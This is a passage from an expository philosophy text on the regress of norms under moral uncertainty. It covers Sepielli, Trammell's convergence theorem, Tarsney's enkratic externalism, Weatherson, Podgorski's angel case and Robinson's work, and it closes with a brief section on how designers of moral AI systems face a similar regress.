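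Sepielli later described a case in which higher-order norms do settle the matter. He is slightly more confident in a moral theory that favours act A than in one that favours act B, but more is at stake on the second theory. My Favourite Theory therefore supports A, and hedging supports B. Suppose his credence is 0.1 in My Favourite Theory and 0.9 in hedging. At the next order, following the more probable norm means hedging, which leads to B. Hedging between the two norms also leads to B if each gives its preferred act a value of 10 and the other act −10. B then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, and A has −8. He can therefore be confident that he should do B without knowing which norm is correct.

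The result depends on equal amounts being at stake on the two second-order norms. If My Favourite Theory gave A a value of 100 and B a value of −100, B would have an expected value of 9 − 10 = −1 and A would have 1, so the third-order norms would disagree. Sepielli thinks there are good reasons to assume equal stakes, but admits that agreement is harder to reach with more acts and more norms. He replies that people deliberate in coarse categories, such as eating meat and not eating it. Partial agreement can also help. If every norm at some order ranks A and B above C and D, an agent has guidance in choosing A over C, though not A over B. These are useful points about human deliberation, but an unbounded agent would notice the finer distinctions.

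### Trammell's convergence theorem

To refute P3, an internalist could try to show that doubts about norms eventually stop mattering. Tarsney calls this hypothesis Convergence. It holds that, for nearly any rational agent, all the norms she takes seriously authorise the same options from some order onward. Tarsney thinks the most promising support for it comes from a theorem the economist Philip Trammell published in 2021.

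Trammell assumes that norms assign values to acts on a common numerical scale. A norm at each order takes the values from the order below and assigns a new value to each act. His first theorem requires the agent to have credence in only finitely many norms and to believe that the same norm is true at every order. The norms must be complete, so that they always assign every act a value, and continuous, so that slight changes in the values from the order below produce only slight changes in the values they assign. They must also be compromising, which means that an act's new value lies strictly between its lowest and highest values at the order below, unless those are equal.

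The range of possible values then narrows at every order, because the lowest value rises and the highest falls. Neither can pass the other, so both approach limits. If the limits were different, the norms would raise the lowest value by some definite amount when applied to those limits. By continuity, they would raise it by almost as much when the values were very close to the limits. That would push the lowest value above its limit, which is impossible. So the limits must be the same, and the range shrinks to a point.

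Compromise alone would not guarantee this at finite orders. A range of length 1 could shrink by 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on, without ever getting shorter than 1/2. Trammell's second theorem doesn't assume continuity or the same norm at every order, but it extends the hierarchy beyond the finite orders into the transfinite ordinals. Any range that remains after the finite orders must shrink again at the next order. A range of real numbers can't keep shrinking through all the ordinals, so it must eventually shrink to a single value.

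Trammell developed his theorems for uncertainty about decision theories, but they also cover moral uncertainty if the moral theories share a scale. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/2 in each of two moral theories, one that gives an act a value of 0 and another that gives it a value of 1. At each higher order, she has a credence of 1/2 in a norm that uses expected value and 1/2 in a cautious norm that averages the expected value and the lowest possible value.

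| Order | Expected value | Cautious norm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Third | 3/8 | 5/16 | 1/16 |
| Fourth | 11/32 | 21/64 | 1/64 |

At the third order, the expected value is the average of 1/2 and 1/4, which is 3/8. The cautious norm gives 5/16, the average of 3/8 and the lowest value, 1/4. The difference between the two norms' values shrinks to a quarter of its size at each new order, and the expected value plus twice the cautious value is always 1, so both tend to 1/3.

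Suppose the alternative is certain to be worth 0.3. The second-order norms rank the two acts differently, since one values the uncertain act at 1/2 and the other at 1/4. But at the third order and every higher order, both values are above 0.3, so she should choose the uncertain act whichever norm is correct.

If the alternative is worth exactly 1/3, the two acts are equally good, but the norms disagree at every finite order. She can discover the tie by working out the limit, but not by going up a few levels. Trammell concludes that the regress can have a solution even if options do not drop out along the way, which is what Sepielli hoped would happen.

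### Where convergence fails

The theorem runs into trouble if the agent gives even a little credence to norms that do not compromise. Suppose an act has a 0.99 chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01 chance of being worth 0, while the alternative is certain to be worth 0.0001. At every order, the agent has a credence of 0.99 in expected value and 0.01 in judging acts by their worst case. The worst-case norm always gives the first act a value of 0. The act's expected value is 0.99 at the first step, 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 at the second, and 0.99ᵏ at step k. From step 917 onwards, this is below 0.0001, so the almost worthless alternative ranks higher under both norms.

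The norms do converge here, but on an absurd answer. The example also casts doubt on Sepielli's claim that it is better to leap later, since this agent would surely do better to act after the first step than after the 917th.

If she also has some credence, at every order, in judging acts by their best case, the range never shrinks, because the worst-case norm always gives the first act 0 and the best-case norm always gives it 1. Trammell points out that the range would still close if, every so often, she took only compromising norms seriously at some order. But he admits that he cannot fully rule out the other norms himself. Someone who finds worst-case reasoning slightly plausible at one order has no obvious reason to dismiss it at another.

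William MacAskill described a case in which the verdict alternates between two acts forever. The first act has a 5/23 chance of being worth 4, and the second has an 18/23 chance of being worth 1. Exactly one of them pays off, and the other is worth 0. The agent has a credence of 18/23 in a norm that ranks acts by expected value and 5/23 in a norm that ranks them by the expected square root of value. On the first norm, the acts are worth 20/23 and 18/23, so the first is better by 2/23. On the second norm, they are worth 10/23 and 18/23, so the second is better by 8/23. She now faces the original problem with the acts swapped, because the second act has a 5/23 chance of being better by four times as much. If she rescales the values at each order, the acts swap again at the next.

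Trammell replies that she may not rescale the values separately at each order. He also rejects the square-root norm because its verdicts depend on the unit of measurement. Taking the square root of 4 halves it, but in units four times as large the same value is 1, which taking the square root leaves unchanged. This is a good answer to MacAskill's case, though it does not help with the worst-case and best-case norms.

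Tarsney objects that several familiar norms do not meet Trammell's conditions. My Favourite Theory is not compromising, because it adopts the value given by the most probable theory even if that is the highest or lowest in the range. My Favourite Option does not seem to assign values on a common scale. Many moral theories leave some options unranked or do not measure how much better one is than another. Plausibly, an unbounded agent should also have some credence in infinitely many norms, with no limit on the values they assign, and this can prevent convergence even if each norm is complete and compromising.

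The theorem therefore does not refute P3. An agent could rely on the theorem only if they were certain that all the norms that violate its conditions are false, and the reason for accepting P3 was that such certainty is unjustified. But Trammell shows that uncertainty at every order need not prevent guidance, so the existence of that uncertainty is not enough to support the regress argument.

### Other ways out for internalists

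Tarsney mentions four further replies in a note. He does not find them particularly promising, but does not try to evaluate them.

- Internalists could reject P2 by letting people act on a norm once their credence in it is high enough, or once their credence in conflicting norms is negligible.
- They could reject P3 by claiming that rationality requires certainty about all truths concerning rationality, which goes further than Michael Titelbaum's Fixed Point Thesis that false beliefs about its requirements are irrational.
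- They could reject P4 and accept that even unbounded agents cannot be fully rational unless they know enough normative truths to escape their doubts.
- They could deny that there is a single sense of "rational" that covers an agent's beliefs as a whole, and allow each order to give its own verdict, as Sepielli's orders of rationality do.

A threshold is perhaps the most natural of these replies, since people rarely worry about norms they consider extremely unlikely. It could also avoid the absurd result in Trammell's worst-case example, if a credence of 0.01 is low enough to ignore. But an internalist who requires a minimum credence in a norm before it applies becomes vulnerable to the Argument from Fallibility. And if that minimum is above one half, someone who divides her credence equally between two conflicting norms at every order will never reach it.

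## Stopping the regress with one norm that binds everyone

Weatherson argues that some norm must bind people whatever they think of it, and he gives that role to the true morality. Tarsney gives it to a single second-order norm, the enkratic principle, which requires people's choices to fit their beliefs about what they have reason to do. On this view, which he calls enkratic externalism, what people ought to do still depends on their moral doubts, but not on their doubts about the enkratic principle itself, so the regress stops at the second order.

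### Reasons and rationality

Enkratic externalism has two core claims. The first is that choosing rationally means responding appropriately to your beliefs about your objective reasons, which are whatever actually counts for or against an option. If Martha thinks the cow's death counts against the steak, that belief should put her off the steak to a matching degree. The second is that rationality and choiceworthiness are different concepts, so someone can believe that an option is rationally required without believing that anything counts in its favour.

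Together these explain why beliefs about reasons matter and beliefs about rationality do not. Martha's suspicion that killing cows is wrong is a belief about her reasons, so it affects what is rational for her. If she also accepts My Favourite Theory and concludes that ordering the steak is rational, that conclusion gives her no further reason to order it. Tarsney needs to claim only that the two kinds of belief can differ in this way, not that people have no reason to be rational.

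The usual enkratic principle is that rationality requires someone to choose an option if she believes that she objectively ought to choose it. This principle covers only simple cases. It is hard to deny if "believes" means "is certain", but false if it means something weaker. For example, Martha may believe that she ought to order the steak because she would enjoy it slightly more, while giving some credence to the view that eating it is a grave wrong. Tarsney therefore follows a suggestion of Ralph Wedgwood's and generalises the principle to maximising expected choiceworthiness. One argument for this is that a proportionate response to a possible reason depends on both how likely the reason is and how strong it would be.

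He treats this rule mainly as a simple example. He prefers a rule of stochastic dominance, which forbids an option only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some level. He thinks the two rules usually agree closely. But the choice between them shows that people can accept enkratic externalism without knowing exactly which norm binds them.

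Both rules need a common scale for comparing moral theories. Tarsney borrows a solution from William MacAskill, who treats moral theories as disagreeing about how much of a single property, choiceworthiness, each option has. Someone unsure how to compare total with average utilitarianism is then unsure which of several versions of each theory is true, where the versions differ in how high the stakes are. This is a doubt about objective reasons, so it is included in the calculation and doesn't require a higher-order norm.

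On Tarsney's view, the woman in Weatherson's four-option example must choose D, which has the highest expected value by her own moral credences, even though she doubts the rule of maximising expected value and her own rule of avoiding the worst led her to C. Weatherson says she must choose A. Both philosophers hold her to a standard she does not accept, but Tarsney's at least takes into account what she thinks is at stake.

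Her beliefs about rationality could still matter indirectly. Suppose she thinks that acting rationally is itself worth 8 units of value, whichever moral theory is true, and is certain that C is the only rational choice. The expected value of C rises from −7 to 1, while D stays at −1, so the enkratic principle now requires C. This doesn't restart the regress, because the same second-order norm still determines which option is required.

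### Heloise and the angel

Tarsney mainly objects that first-order externalism can require people to choose an option they are certain is worse than another. For example, if impartial utilitarianism is true, first-order externalism can forbid someone to favour her family even though she is certain that she has most reason to do so. A first-order externalist might answer that such certainty is irrational, so Tarsney relies on a case from Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* in which the person's certainty is correct.

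An angel brings Heloise a present and tells her something very good will happen if she opens it. She knows the angel is honest and understands perfectly what is good and bad. She hears a squeal inside the box and can tell it holds either an azzip or a buzzip, both rare creatures. She has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories of value, which disagree about what happens if she opens the present.

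| Outcome | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| She releases an azzip | 1 | −2 |
| She releases a buzzip | −2 | 1 |
| She leaves the box closed | 0 | 0 |

Since the angel is honest, the box holds an azzip if Theory A is true and a buzzip if Theory B is true. Either way, opening it is certain to be worth 1. But Heloise doesn't know which theory is true, so she has a credence of 0.5 that it holds each creature. On Theory A, opening the box has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, and Theory B gives the same result. Whichever theory is true, an externalist who combines it with Heloise's factual credences must tell her to leave the box closed. In a companion case, an honest devil promises something very bad. Opening that box is certain to be worth −2, but the externalist's calculation still gives −0.5.

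Many rules for moral uncertainty fail here too. If Heloise calculates the expected value of opening the angel's present on each theory and then averages the results, she also gets −0.5. Podgorski instead calculates each theory's verdict using the credences she would have if that theory were true. Given Theory A, the box certainly holds an azzip, and given Theory B, it certainly holds a buzzip. Opening it is worth 1 either way, so the average is 1. The same method gives −2 for the devil's present. Tarsney's version of expected choiceworthiness also gives the right answers, because it assigns values to combinations of a theory and an outcome. First-order externalists cannot make the same correction without taking Heloise's moral credences into account. Tarsney calls the objection "all but decisive".

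In *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, Robinson replies that externalists can describe Heloise's choice more simply. Heloise is certain that the angel is trustworthy, which is a fact about the angel, and if it is, opening the present is worth 1. She can ignore both the creatures and the theories.

Robinson supports this with a case that involves no moral doubt. A friend who is nice to you 90 per cent of the time offers you a pie, which is either an azzi pie or a buzzi pie. One kind contains delicious stew, worth 1, and the other contains exploding ink, worth −2, but you don't know which is which. If you consider only the two kinds of pie, eating it has an expected value of −0.5. If you also consider who is offering it, the value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. From an enemy who is nice only 10 per cent of the time, the value would be −1.7.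 The first calculation is obviously wrong because it leaves out evidence about the giver. Robinson thinks externalists can say that Podgorski's calculation leaves out the angel's honesty in the same way.

The comparison is helpful but doesn't fully answer the objection. Adding the kinds of pie and the bakery's naming rule to the second calculation still gives 0.7, but adding detail in Heloise's case changes the answer. If Theory A is true and we divide the possibility that the angel is trustworthy according to which creature it has brought, releasing a buzzip still has a value of −2. Heloise still has a credence of 0.5 that the box holds one, so the total falls back to −0.5. To keep the total at 1, the externalist has to value the buzzip's release as if Theory B were true, which looks very much like taking her moral uncertainty into account. Robinson accepts that externalists must say more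 about what makes a kind of uncertainty relevant.

Robinson also gives a harder case for externalists. You have an urgent message for Zoe, a wise friend who spends her Saturdays on whatever cause she judges worthiest. If relieving poverty matters most, she is probably at the homeless shelter, and if relationships matter most, she is probably helping her new neighbours move in. Your credences in moral theories affect where you should look for her, so moral uncertainty seems relevant even on an externalist view. Robinson argues that externalists can avoid this conclusion by adopting a more specific account of relevance and giving up the usual definition of moral uncertainty as uncertainty about moral facts. This is plausible in Zoe's case, since your moral credences are only evidence of where she is, and her diary would be just as useful. Robinson concludes that such cases are not a good reason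 to reject externalism, but doesn't argue that externalism is true.

Weatherson might prefer to say that Heloise should leave the angel's present closed. If she opens it because the angel called it good, without knowing what is good about it, she seems to be moved by the concern for goodness as such that he thinks is a fetish. On this view, she should respond to the suffering that one of the creatures might cause. Podgorski thinks this is probably the externalist's best reply, but objects that it would also have to condemn people who are moved by fairness, cruelty or loyalty. Weatherson does not condemn such motives, and accepts that people can properly avoid an act because it might be cowardly or free-riding. So the problem could arise again if an angel promised Heloise that opening the present would be fair.

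Tarsney denies that a similar case counts against his own view. No consistent norm of rationality can require an option that someone correctly believes is irrational. Such a norm can require an option that she wrongly believes is irrational, but he does not find this troubling, because the belief need not give her a reason against the option.

### Value or technique

Weatherson's preference for an external standard about value over one about technique has some appeal. If A is the right option in his example, choosing it presumably protects something that matters. It is less obvious why anyone should care whether the woman has correctly averaged three moral theories when at least two of them are false.

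An enkratic externalist can agree that A is objectively right and that it would be better if she chose it. The principle that requires D is about rationality, so it doesn't conflict with morality over what is valuable. Tarsney denies that this means the two sides are simply answering different questions, because opponents such as Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden deny that any important sense of "ought" depends on moral uncertainty.

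Weatherson also disagrees with him about what is rational, as his example of Bob shows. Bob's colleague thinks welfare consists only of appreciating beauty and of personal love. Bob is fairly sure this is wrong, and it is. Art doesn't move him, and he has nothing more to learn from it. He skips a gallery on his way home because the direct route is slightly more convenient, and Weatherson thinks this is perfectly rational.

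But suppose Bob has a credence of 0.05 in his colleague's theory, which gives a gallery visit a value of 10. His own theory gives the visit no value, and both theories give the shorter walk a value of 0.1. The visit has an expected value of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is higher than the walk's 0.1, so by the standard of expected choiceworthiness he is irrational to skip it. Weatherson contrasts him with Ricky, who is baking a cake for himself and is fairly sure that a bottle contains syrup, though it might contain arsenic. Ricky would be irrational to use it because he would be risking his health, which is part of his welfare, whereas Bob risks missing only something that might have been part of his welfare but isn't.

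Bob's choice seems reasonable, which counts against maximising expected choiceworthiness. But the example is easier to accept because little is at stake and Bob happens to be right. If his colleague's theory were true, Weatherson's approach would seem to imply that Bob was failing to look after his own welfare, even if he had excellent grounds for rejecting the theory.

Other philosophers have stopped the regress at a norm of rationality. John Broome, in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), compares some norms to laws of strict liability, under which people can be liable even if they are not at fault. His principle, Enkrasia, requires people to intend to do what they believe they ought to do. What someone ought to do, in Broome's sense, depends on the value of the prospects open to her, which is a kind of expected value. Tarsney therefore considers Enkrasia very close to maximising expected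 choiceworthiness. Krister Bykvist tentatively concluded in 2013 that when people are unsure what rationality requires, there is still an answer about what it is rational for them to prefer, one that doesn't depend on their views about rationality.

Tarsney finds arguments like Weatherson's point about judgement in Broome and Bykvist. Adam Elga reached a similar conclusion about belief, holding that some norms for responding to evidence must be dogmatic about their own correctness. MacAskill noted the threat of regress in his 2014 doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty*, where he also named metanormativism.

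### Carla's rule

Weatherson needs a norm for handling uncertainty too, because he condemns Carla for using the unmarked bottle. His idea of wrongness is partly objective and partly subjective, since it depends on what people believe about the facts but not on what they believe about morality.

Suppose Carla thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bottle contains arsenic. A sweeter cake is worth 1, and poisoning the guests is worth −10,000. Using the bottle has an expected value of 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−10,000) = −9.001, so she should leave it alone. But Carla sincerely believes that people should ignore any chance below 1 in 100. If Weatherson still condemns her, he is holding her to a rule about risk that she rejects. As an externalist, he can do this consistently, but his external standard now includes a rule for handling doubt as well as an account of what is valuable.

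He could reply that the rule for Carla protects her guests, who matter morally, while a rule for Martha protects a cow that may not. That reply depends on treating factual and moral doubt differently, and the regress gives no reason to do so. An even stricter externalist could judge by actual outcomes alone and say that Carla does nothing wrong because the bottle is harmless. Each of the following standards would stop the regress equally well, provided that it applies to people who reject it.

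| External standard | Carla uses the bottle | Martha orders the steak |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes, valued by the true morality | Permissible | Permissible |
| The true morality, allowing for factual doubt | Wrong | Permissible |
| Expected choiceworthiness, allowing for factual and moral doubt | Irrational | Irrational, if she has a credence of 0.1 in the strict theory |

So the regress alone cannot determine where it should stop. Weatherson needs his other arguments, such as those about guilt and fetishism, to show why Carla's doubts matter and Martha's don't. Tarsney needs his account of rationality to explain why the regress stops at the second order and not the third. Tarsney's position has the advantage of applying one rule to both kinds of doubt, but anyone convinced by Bob's example will think it treats them too much alike.

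MacAskill and Toby Ord object that treating factual and moral doubt differently has strange practical results. In their example, Sophie is sure that she should not eat an animal that is a person, but isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If only factual doubt matters, she might have to work hard to find out which kind of doubt she has, which seems bizarre. The same objection appears in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which they wrote with Bykvist.

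Robinson replies that metanormativists face a similar problem, because many of them think that what people ought to do depends on their exact credences, which can also be worth investigating. Besides, the kind of doubt Sophie has may affect what she ought to do without giving her a reason to investigate it, since knowing the answer would not tell her which moral theory is true.

Weatherson discusses an example from a paper by D. Moller that makes such an investigation seem less odd. Frank, the dean of a medical school, can choose between two research plans, one of which involves slightly less paperwork. Four of the ten members of his ethics committee think that this plan would be a moral catastrophe. Weatherson says that Frank should take their concerns into account if they know something about the plan's effects that he doesn't, but not if they merely hold a different philosophical theory.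 It would be quite natural for Frank to ask them which it is, but much less natural to think that he should ignore them if they answer that all ten members agree about the effects.

### Designers who disagree

Some of these questions also arise when people design AI systems that make moral decisions. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, considers what designers should do when people disagree about which decisions such a system should make and which methods would produce the right ones. Designers should avoid arbitrary choices, but this leads to a regress like the one metanormativists face. They might let the people affected vote on how the system should treat a certain kind of case, but some people will prefer a method that gives more weight to those with the most at stake. If the designers shouldn't choose between these methods arbitrarily, they need a further method for choosing.

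Choosing well-meaning people to make these decisions would not remove the problem. In an earlier paper, Robinson cites an account of how serious moral disagreement can arise even among people who have similar moral views and are strongly motivated to be moral. The designers' regress also doesn't require uncertainty. Even if everyone were completely confident in a different method, the designers would still have to justify choosing one.

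Robinson argues that existing strategies for handling the metanormative regress would have designers stop at a point that is either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement. Enkratic externalism could make the stopping point arbitrary because, even if everyone is rationally required to maximise expected choiceworthiness, designers who build that rule into a system take sides against people who reject it. A strategy based on convergence might avoid taking sides, but designers would have to identify the methods that people accept at each level, put the methods' verdicts on a common scale and work out whether those verdicts eventually agree. Robinson proposes a new strategy and argues that it is better than the existing ones.
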